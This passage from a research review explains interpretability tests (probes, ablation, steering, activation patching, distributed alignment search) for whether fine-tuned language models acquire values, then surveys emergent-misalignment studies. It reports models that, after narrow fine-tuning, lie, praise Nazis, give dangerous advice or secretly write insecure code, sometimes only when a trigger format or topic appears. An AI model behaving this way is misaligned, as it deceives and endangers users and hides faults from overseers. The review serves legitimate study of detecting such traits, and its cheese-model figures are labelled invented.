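Jiang and colleagues then used DPO to train 50 versions of the model, each to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from short lists. The preferred word produced the strongest signal of any option in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% afterwards. The signal also rose when the word appeared in ordinary sentences, roughly 25 times as much as for control words. The models wrote fewer comments when asked to use their preferred words as names in computer code, as they did when the researchers raised the signal directly.

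Training a model to favor the word "grapefruit" raised the signal, even though that is about as shallow as a learned preference can be. So a similar rise in a model trained on honesty would not show that the model had acquired a value. The signal doesn't seem to measure the appeal of the options either. It did not rise in the same way on the preferred word in the user's list, and raising it there did not make the model choose that word more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing.

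They suggest that the signal could help uncover a model's goals without relying on the model's own reports. It is not very sensitive at present, since even after training, another option produced the strongest signal in nearly two thirds of trials. It might still help measure how far a preference extends. If the signal rose both when the cheese model recommended cream cheese and when it recommended a cheap poster, training probably affected more than the model's opinions about cheese, although a broad proxy could produce the same result.

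### Probing the cheese models

Li and colleagues judged the cheese models by their answers, but the checks on probes could also be applied to them. Suppose someone trains a probe to separate the cheeses favoured in the transcripts from those rejected. The probe might learn to detect the cheeses' names, national origin or price. The table shows roughly how an ideal probe of each kind would score. The last column uses new, non-cheese goods labelled by price, split equally among cheap American, expensive American, cheap imported and expensive imported items.

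| What the probe reads | Cheeses in the transcripts | Same cheeses, random labels | Selectivity | Balanced set of new goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of cheeses | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 50% |
| American origin | 100% | 50% | 50 points | 50% |
| Low price | 100% | 50% | 50 points | 100% |

The control task shows whether a probe has memorised names, but not whether it detects origin or price. Only the balanced set can show that. It would be better still to train the probe on balanced data from the start, as von Klinski and colleagues did for truth. Even then, the probe might be detecting familiarity or another proxy that the set does not separate from price.

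A probe that passed all of these tests would show that the model represents affordability, not that it prefers affordable things. A model needs to represent what things cost to avoid cheap goods as much as to favour them. Researchers should always run the probe on the base model too, because it probably represents cost already. If the probe does equally well on the base model, its success is no evidence that fine-tuning instilled a value.

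Even if the probe is trained on the model's choices instead of on prices, it may still detect only price if the affordability model nearly always chooses the cheaper item. For a better comparison, researchers could adapt Han and colleagues' method. They could tell the base model to favour affordable things, find the direction that separates its responses from those it gives under the opposite instruction, and check whether the fine-tuned model moves along that direction without any instruction. A clear shift when it recommends cars and paintings would be more informative than any probe for price, though the shift could still come from a greater readiness to talk about cost.

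Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who accurately forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them or invest by them. Drawing on a 2023 paper by Harding, they hold that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses it, and it can sometimes be wrong. A probe tests only whether the information is there. The model's mistakes offer a way to test more than that. If the model recommends an expensive cheese because it wrongly represents it as cheap, its choice depends on what it represents about cost, and a memorised list of cheeses would not explain the error.

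## Does the model's behaviour depend on that representation?

Researchers test whether a model uses what it represents about price by changing the activations while the model runs and seeing whether its recommendation changes.

### Removing or adding a direction

Ablation removes a direction *d*, again a vector of length 1, from the residual stream *h*. The simplest version is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\, d$$

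Zero ablation sets the position of an activation *h* along a direction *d* to zero and leaves everything else unchanged. It tests whether the direction is necessary for a behaviour. If a model stops favouring cheap products when its price direction is zeroed, the preference depended on that direction. But if *h·d* normally runs from 4 for cheap products to 8 for expensive ones, later layers might treat 0 as an absurdly low price, not as a missing one. Researchers often use the average instead, here 6, so that every product seems to have the same price.

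Steering by addition tests whether more of the direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The number α sets the steering strength. When Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with their value directions, a higher α raised its scores on the values questionnaire but lowered them on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They used the highest α that lowered the MMLU score by less than 5 points. This limit keeps the model competent, but the model might still never reach such activations without steering.

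### Swapping activations between inputs

*When Every Choice Is Correct*, a 2026 study of how language models pick numbers, distinguishes imposing a change within one prompt from transferring a natural contrast between two prompts. Activation patching does the latter. In an example from Makelov, Lange and Nanda's *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store one component's activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component matters for the answer. The test does not show what the component represents, which could be the landmark, the country or just the word "Paris".

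An interchange intervention adds a hypothesis about what the activations represent. Researchers write down a simple procedure that the model might be following, such as "compare the two prices, then recommend the cheaper product". They choose two inputs, a base and a source, and copy only the activations that supposedly represent price from the source run into the base run. For a single direction, the new activations are

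$$h'_b = h_b + (d \cdot h_s - d \cdot h_b)\, d$$

where *h_b* and *h_s* are the activations in the base and source runs. The researchers make the same swap in the hypothesised procedure and check whether the two outputs agree. Interchange accuracy, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses to measure partial success, is the share of swaps on which they do:

$$\text{interchange accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[M_{X \leftarrow s_i}(b_i) = H_{X \leftarrow s_i}(b_i)\right]$$

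*M* is the model and *H* is the hypothesised procedure. The subscript means that the variable *X* has the setting it would have on source input *s_i*, while everything else comes from base input *b_i*. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't.

The correct prediction often differs from the source's own answer. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) gives an arithmetic example from tests of a model that handles both images and text. In the base problem, the intermediate result is 2 and the next step adds 3. In the source problem, the intermediate result is 12 and the final answer is 11. If the swap transfers the intermediate result, the model should answer 15, whereas an answer of 11 would mean the swap copied the source's final answer. None of the 384 swaps, all on the same 16 pairs of problems, produced the predicted answer, but 24 produced the source's final answer,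 so the swaps affected the model without supporting the hypothesis.

Researchers rarely know in advance which activations to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds them by adjusting a direction, or a subspace of several directions, until swapping it produces the predicted outputs as often as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied a version of DAS to a game in which Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, decides whether a price falls within a stated range. The hypothesised procedures had true-or-false intermediate steps, such as whether the price exceeds the lower limit. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, report that interchange accuracy in that study was around 85%, even on tests unlike the training examples. This is good evidence that a language model can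 use an internal comparison of prices, but it doesn't show that the model prefers low prices, because Alpaca was following an instruction.

### A price swap in the cheese models

The closest thing to an internal test of the cheese models is *MSM preference-AFT LoRAs*, a bare model card. It reports that cheese fine-tuning aligned more with an "America" direction in the weights after training on the pro-America documents. This correlation doesn't show what drives the models' choices, so the example below is illustrative and all its numbers are invented.

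Suppose a user asks a model whether to buy a cheap imported car or an expensive American one, and gives both prices. Researchers have already found a price direction by comparing the model's activations for cheap and expensive products, without looking at its recommendations. The imported car is at −2 along this direction and the American car is at +2. The researchers swap the two values and let the model finish its answer.

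If the affordability model scores each car as the negative of its price position, the import gets 2 and the American car gets −2. The difference is 4, so the probability of recommending the import is σ(4), or 98%. After the swap, the difference is −4 and the probability is 2%. If the pro-America model gives 3 points to any American car and none to an import, it recommends the import 5% of the time both before and after the swap.

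The mixed model, which halves both weights, recommends the import 62% of the time before the swap and 3% afterwards. Its choice also flips, so a flip shows that price matters but doesn't rule out other influences. The change in the score difference is more informative. It is 8 for the affordability model, 4 for the mixed model and 0 for the pro-America model.

The table shows how often answers might flip over many such trials. The last column is for a model that has only memorised which cheeses to recommend.

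| Intervention (invented results) | Affordability | Pro-America | List of cheeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the prices of two cheeses from the transcripts | 91% | 4% | 3% |
| Swap the prices of two cars | 88% | 5% | 6% |
| Swap the national origins of two cars | 7% | 90% | 5% |
| Copy in price activations from a reworded prompt with the same prices | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Swap the prices of two cars, then ask which costs less | 95% | 94% | 95% |

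Swapping prices doesn't affect the model with the memorised list, because it chooses by cheese name and has no entries for cars. Without the question in the last row, the low figures for the other two models could just mean that the researchers had failed to find the price direction. If a swap changes which car the model calls cheaper but not which car it recommends, the model represents price in those activations but does not use them to choose.

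If 176 of 200 swaps of car prices flip the affordability model's recommendation, the hypothesis "recommend the cheaper car" has an interchange accuracy of 0.88. For the pro-America model, the same hypothesis scores 0.05, while "recommend the American car", which predicts no flips, scores 0.95. But "recommend the American car" would also score well if swapping the prices did nothing. Swapping the cars' national origins tests it better, because the hypothesis then predicts a flip.

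### The maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test on a network that really did look for cheese. The network was one of 15 that Langosco and colleagues, who ran the CoinRun experiment, had trained to solve mazes. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which are designed for processing images. At each step it receives a small picture of the maze and moves up, down, left or right, or stays put.

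Reinforcement learning rewarded the network for reaching a piece of cheese, over 200 million steps in 100,000 randomly generated mazes. The cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, so training could not distinguish going to the cheese from going to the top-right corner.

The researchers then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. They examined 5,239 mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner diverge. The network reached the cheese in about 71% of them and headed for the corner in many of the others. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the decision square mattered even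 when the number of steps was the same, although it doesn't affect the length of the walk. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network learned several goals, including both the intended goal and the proxy, and that the context affects which one it pursues.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. The team found 11 channels with high activations at the location of the cheese. To test these channels, the team replaced their activations with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the network mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

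A broader measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the probabilities of the network's moves by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues point out that such an average can hide large changes at a few pivotal squares.

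The team also edited the channels directly. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often made the network go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. In 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, the probability of a correct move, averaged along the path to the target, was 0.647 after editing channel 55 and 0.695 after editing all 11 channels. Putting real cheese at the target worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team did not find.

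Steering worked in only one direction for each vector. The team computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the network to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away.

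In most of the mazes the team examined closely, subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The 11 channels therefore seem to represent where the cheese is, not how strongly the network pursues it. The experiment reveals the goal indirectly, because the network follows the cheese's apparent location when the team changes it. The price swap is similar because it changes the facts a preference acts on without changing the preference.

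Later work has extended these tests to language models, where a goal usually isn't a location on a map. *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* examines versions of Qwen-14B that misbehave in many areas after fine-tuning on narrow material such as bad medical advice. Adding one direction to the original chat model made it misbehave, and ablating that direction from a fine-tuned model almost eliminated the misbehaviour. Ablating the same direction also reduced misbehaviour in models fine-tuned on other data. Testing both addition and removal gives stronger evidence than steering alone. Jiang and colleagues propose testing whether misaligned training raises their expected-success signal for misaligned actions. Neither the misalignment direction nor that signal shows what a model is aiming at as clearly as channel 55 did.

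### Effects that a model would not produce by itself

An intervention can create activations that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a model's natural activations all lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. The team found that three common methods produce such unnatural activations: patching along a difference of means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS.

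A departure from the model's usual activations is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it triggers computations that the model never performs on ordinary inputs, especially when these produce the expected behaviour. A model that recommends cheap cars only under strong steering may have no preference for them, since steering can make a model produce many outputs it otherwise wouldn't.

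However, steering is sometimes less artificial. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that fine-tuning with low-rank adapters often amounts to adding a constant vector that steers the model towards a general concept. In such cases, adding a similar vector at a similar strength imitates what training did, but adding one several times stronger goes beyond it.

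### The subspace patching illusion

Swapping a subspace can mislead even when both inputs are ordinary. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number *x*, and its three hidden units hold *x*, 0 and *x*. The output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

so the network simply returns *x*. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. The third does all the work.

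Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't change the third unit. The hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch worked by using variation in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive. The result therefore makes it look as if this direction carries the input to the output when it doesn't.

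The team found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. In their sentences, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something away, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. Earlier research had found that the model uses information about the order of the names and that the feed-forward step in layer 8 contributes little. The team still found a direction for name order inside that step using DAS. They measured each patch by the percentage by which it reduced the model's preference for the correct name, in log-odds. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

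| What the team patched | Drop in preference for the correct name | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward step | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in that step | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
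| The same direction, without the part that the attention heads which pick out the name cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole feed-forward step slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer, but patching one direction within it nearly halved that preference. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that has no effect by itself. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in a similar check, and further tests suggested that the model uses it. Makelov and colleagues also argue that a rank-1 change to the weights can work through a dormant pathway, which would help explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that did not appear to store them.

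Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the test for an illusion would also classify the third unit of the small network as one, even though that unit obviously carries the signal. The unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which cannot affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second component gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

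This objection holds only if the remaining vector is left short. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, brings the output back to 5. But the misleading direction then passes the test too, because when a network has a single output, only one direction can affect that output. The small network is therefore a good illustration of the problem but is not enough to determine how to detect it.

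The dispute over GPT-2 is more substantial. Wu and colleagues regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. They also argue that a large percentage drop in log-odds can be trivial. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by half but the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues prefer log-odds because several components often share a task. If intervening on each of three components removed half of the original preference, intervening on all three would reverse it.

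Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment on factual recall in which the team trained and tested a direction on the same single pair of facts. They recommend training on many pairs and testing on others. They would regard a dormant pathway found under those conditions as an interesting discovery about the network. But a claim about the model's values needs evidence of what the model normally uses, and finding a pathway it could use doesn't provide that.

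### How large should the effect be?

A bigger effect might seem to be better evidence, but Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, argue that it often isn't. They compare each learned direction with whole-state patching, which copies all the activations at the same location and so involves no training. If *G* is the effect of copying everything and *e(d_i)* is the effect of patching along one of a full set of directions at right angles to each other, then approximately

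$$G \approx \sum_i e(d_i)$$

Suppose copying every direction shifts the log-odds by 1, but copying only one shifts them by 3. The remaining directions must then shift them by about −2. The single-direction patch leaves out these opposing effects, which are part of the model's normal computation.

Such excesses are common. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the direction DAS found at the end of the network had three times the effect of replacing the whole input. DAS usually trains towards complete certainty in the predicted answer, so it keeps favouring directions with larger effects. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the natural effect.

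In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test how often successful interventions depend on pathways that a model never normally uses. The planted pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions relied on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", when the pathways were easy to detect in individual units, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes got most of their effect from the planted pathways. Checking whether the patched activations looked unusual did not expose these cases, because the activations that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the others were.

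In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of relying on unusual activity in later units. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a grammar task when the researchers prevented DAS from using the directions that most plausibly carried the answer. Their check can miss unusual combinations of individually normal activations, so the true rates could be higher. Still, hidden pathways seem to be a greater danger when researchers optimise a direction to produce the behaviour they hope to explain. This is a reason to find the cheese models' price direction from prices rather than from recommendations.

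### When ablation shows nothing

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and others, who found backup components in language models that become active when researchers ablate an earlier component. Suppose a component adds 3 points to the score of the cheaper product, and its backup normally adds nothing. If the backup adds 2.5 when the component is missing, ablation lowers the score by only 0.5, although the component was responsible for all 3 points.

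Redundancy causes a similar problem even when no backup switches on. The maze network had more ways of tracking cheese than the 11 channels, so removing those channels would not necessarily stop it from heading for cheese. A preference that survives ablation may therefore still depend on the direction in ordinary use. Researchers can also remove later components whose activity changes after the ablation. Removing too much can damage the model's general ability, so they also need to test the model on unrelated tasks.

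### What would make a convincing case?

To show convincingly that a model has learned to value affordability, researchers would find a price direction in one area, such as groceries, and test it on cars, paintings and holidays. Swapping prices should flip recommendations in all of these areas, including for pairs of products not used to find the direction. If the recommendations flip only for cheese, the model has probably learned something narrower.

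If researchers copy in price activations from a translated prompt, or from one that lists the same products in the opposite order, the model's choice should not flip, because only the wording or order has changed. Reversing the order helps check whether the activations track an option's position, as the GYROval directions may.

*Lost with a Map* (2026) gives an example of good controls. It replaced a model's activations for a detail stated earlier in a conversation with activations for a different detail. The model's preference reversed in every version tested, and the share of answers giving the new detail rose from around 10% to around 60%. A random change of the same size, activations for unrelated content, and activations for the correct new content in a neighbouring position each weakened the original preference but did not reverse it. For a price swap, the equivalent controls would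 be a random change of the same size, activations for the products' colours, and price activations placed at the wrong words.

The effect should also be about as large as the effect of making the same change in the prompt. If swapping the prices in the prompt shifts the log-odds of recommending a car by 4, swapping the price activations should shift them by about 4, or by less if the model also represents price elsewhere. A shift of 12 would suggest that the intervention is a powerful way to control the model but doesn't reflect how the model normally chooses.

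A successful swap still needs to be backed up by tests on unaltered inputs. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports a swap that changes a model's answer from blue to red when it is asked what colour someone believes a cup to be. The paper warns that a subspace can pass such a test without being part of the model's own mechanism, so the researchers also ablated the relevant subspaces on unaltered inputs to check that the model used them. In the cheese models, averaging out the price direction should likewise weaken the preference for cheap cars and paintings without making the model worse at describing them.

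Researchers should also run all these tests on the base model, with a prompt format it can follow. If swapping prices flips the base model's recommendations as often as the trained model's, the model already chose by price before it was trained on the cheese transcripts.

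## Did narrow training produce a general trait or a narrow habit?

The price swap tests whether a preference learned from cheese extends to cars and paintings. Researchers have studied this kind of spread most closely with a bad trait, after finding in 2025 that training on a very narrow dataset could change a model's behaviour on almost any subject.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests. In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The team called this emergent misalignment.

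*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, the code was still insecure, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned on the standard questions, which suggests that the apparent motive matters more than the code.

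The rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on 8 selected questions but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Another model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A misaligned answer is one that scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The fine-tuned models can still refuse plainly harmful requests, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), so the training did not simply disable their safeguards.

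Later studies, however, found some misalignment in models trained on the educational control. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions had a similar classroom framing. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on both kinds of insecure code. The models trained on the educational code gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on the ordinary code, the reverse of what we would expect from the original study.

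A model can fit the 6,000 training examples equally well in at least two ways. It can learn a habit of writing insecure code, or it can become malicious in general and write insecure code as a result. Training evidently produced some of the general trait, though only one in five answers was misaligned, even on the selected questions.

### Forcing the narrow solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested whether a model could learn the narrow solution at all. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), they worked with bad medical advice, which produces the general trait more reliably than code does. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

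$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}, \qquad L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here *p* comes from the model in training, *q* comes from the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives a sensible answer with probability 0.9 and a reckless one with probability 0.1. If fine-tuning makes the two equally likely, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the probabilities stay the same, the divergence is 0.

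*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tests a similar penalty as a safeguard but computes it on the fine-tuning data, where it also hinders the learning the developer wants. Computing it on other subjects leaves the model free to change on medical questions.

The narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary training does not produce it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions on efficiency (how much a change of a given size lowers the training loss) and stability (how little a slight disturbance to the solution raises the loss). The general solution did better on both.

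A likely reason is that the narrow solution requires the model to check that the question is medical as well as give bad advice. Every training question is medical, so any part of the weight change that implements this check doesn't lower the loss. The general solution can strengthen something the model already represents, such as a reckless or malicious character.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning-rate schedule. None of the 29 schedules they tried combined better behaviour on other subjects with a similar or lower training loss. This result fits the idea that training favours the general solution, but they tested only one model and one domain, so such a narrower solution may exist elsewhere.

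### Do different datasets lead to the same trait?

If training tends to strengthen a general trait that the model already represents, models fine-tuned on different bad data should change in similar ways. Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported such similarity in 2025, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between their models' misalignment directions. Nadaf used a related measure on three of the team's published models and found a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for comparable random adapters.

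All three models had learned from bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared more varied datasets and found that the similarity depends strongly on format.

| Fine-tuning data compared | Model | Mean cosine similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.77 |
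| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.04 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes rewritten as code | Qwen2.5-32B | −0.12 |

The unpopular tastes include a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on such harmless data can also cause emergent misalignment, and it moved Qwen in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice did. A developer who trains harmless preferences into a model can't assume that only those preferences will change.

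Ablation experiments confirmed that the directions differ. Ablating the medical model's own misalignment direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but ablating the insecure-code model's direction in the medical model raised them to 15.28%. So harmful datasets do not all strengthen a single "general misalignment" direction.

Li, Dai and colleagues could also predict which prompts would make a model misbehave. They took 822 user prompts and measured, in the original model, how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the fine-tuning prompts, then graded the fine-tuned model's answers. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical).

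This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer for each combination. But the original models showed almost no such trend (−0.07), so the trend is not just due to some prompts leading any model to give bad answers. Fine-tuning produced a broad trait that became weaker further from the training data.

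### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated what the general trait consists of. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect answers in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. All the incorrect datasets produced broad misalignment, and the corresponding correct ones did not.

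To find out what had changed, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to reveal misalignment and ranked the features by how much more active they were, on average, in the fine-tuned models. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that made it most misaligned without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent. Subtracting these features from the fine-tuned models' activations made the models less misaligned.

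The strongest feature, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also activates on prompts that ask a model to play a character in order to bypass its safeguards. Several of the other features concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

The researchers chose these features partly because steering with them caused misalignment, so that effect alone doesn't show that fine-tuning uses them. Stronger evidence is that they became more active after fine-tuning and that subtracting them reduced the trained misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature also separated all the aligned models from the misaligned ones. Its activity gave an earlier warning than the behavioural test, rising clearly when only 5% of the training data was bad and the test still showed no misalignment.

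Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas from its pretraining text. They propose that fine-tuning on incorrect answers strengthens the personas that make such answers more likely, which also makes the other behaviour associated with those personas more likely. In support of this, reasoning models rewarded for bad advice sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

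The trait still has several components. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm and produced more absurd answers, while training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The team searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

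Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B give stronger evidence that training depends on such a structure. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he had the model read the same responses after a description of a reckless speaker and after a description of a cautious one, and used the differences in activations to find a small persona subspace. Removing this subspace throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice in the training data, so the intervention did not separate the general trait from the narrow habit. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment.

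### How easily does the trait disappear?

Wang and colleagues found that a little more training almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code. The misalignment score fell to 0.1% after 35 steps on secure code, a little over a hundred examples, and to 0.5% after the same number of steps on correct health advice. But at the end of the longer retraining runs, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on another subject had mostly removed the general trait but left more of the original habit than retraining on secure code did.

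The speed of this recovery may not be typical. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples also seemed to erase misalignment, but differences in response length explained much of the effect. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Standard questions can also miss misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the usual questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25% when a system prompt asked the model to format its answer as a Python string, as in a coding task. Models trained on recipes that were poisonous only when they contained fish gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions but some to questions about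 the sea. When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip.

A topic or format from the training data triggered the behaviour in these models, but it went far beyond insecure code or poisonous recipes. To tell a general trait from a narrow habit, researchers therefore need to vary both the situation and the kind of behaviour they test.

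### Predicting how values generalise

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how training on one desirable value affects others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. Some are standards of honesty, such as giving frank feedback on creative work, while others are closer to rules of style, such as avoiding padding. Existing preference data covered 49 of the 66 values well enough for training.

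The researchers used four base models, Olmo-3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 8 and 30 billion. For each of the 49 values, they trained one copy of each model with DPO on 4,000 comparisons and another with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 synthetic examples. To give DPO a suitable starting point, they first trained each model on instruction-following examples that involved none of the 66 values.

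They tested every copy on all 66 values using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Another language model graded how well each response followed the value in question, giving an average between 0 and 1. If *a* is the average for value *v₂* before training on value *v₁*, and *a′* is the average afterwards, the generalisation score is

$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \geq a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

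Suppose a model scores 0.60 for admitting uncertainty. If training on frank feedback raises this to 0.70, the change is scored as 0.10/0.40, or 0.25, because training closed a quarter of the gap to perfect adherence. If training lowers it to 0.45, the change is scored as −0.15/0.60, or −0.25, because the model lost a quarter of the adherence it had. Training on a value closed an average of 26% to 42% of the gap for that same value, depending on the model and method.

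The team then tried to predict these scores without using the trained models. They represented each value as a vector in five ways and used the cosine similarity between two vectors to predict how much training on one value would promote the other.

| Representation | How the researchers computed it |
|---|---|
| Description | A separate text model turned the value's written definition into a vector |
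| Example responses | The same text model compared responses that support the value with responses that oppose it |
| Weights | They fine-tuned one copy on supporting responses and another on opposing ones, then subtracted the weights |
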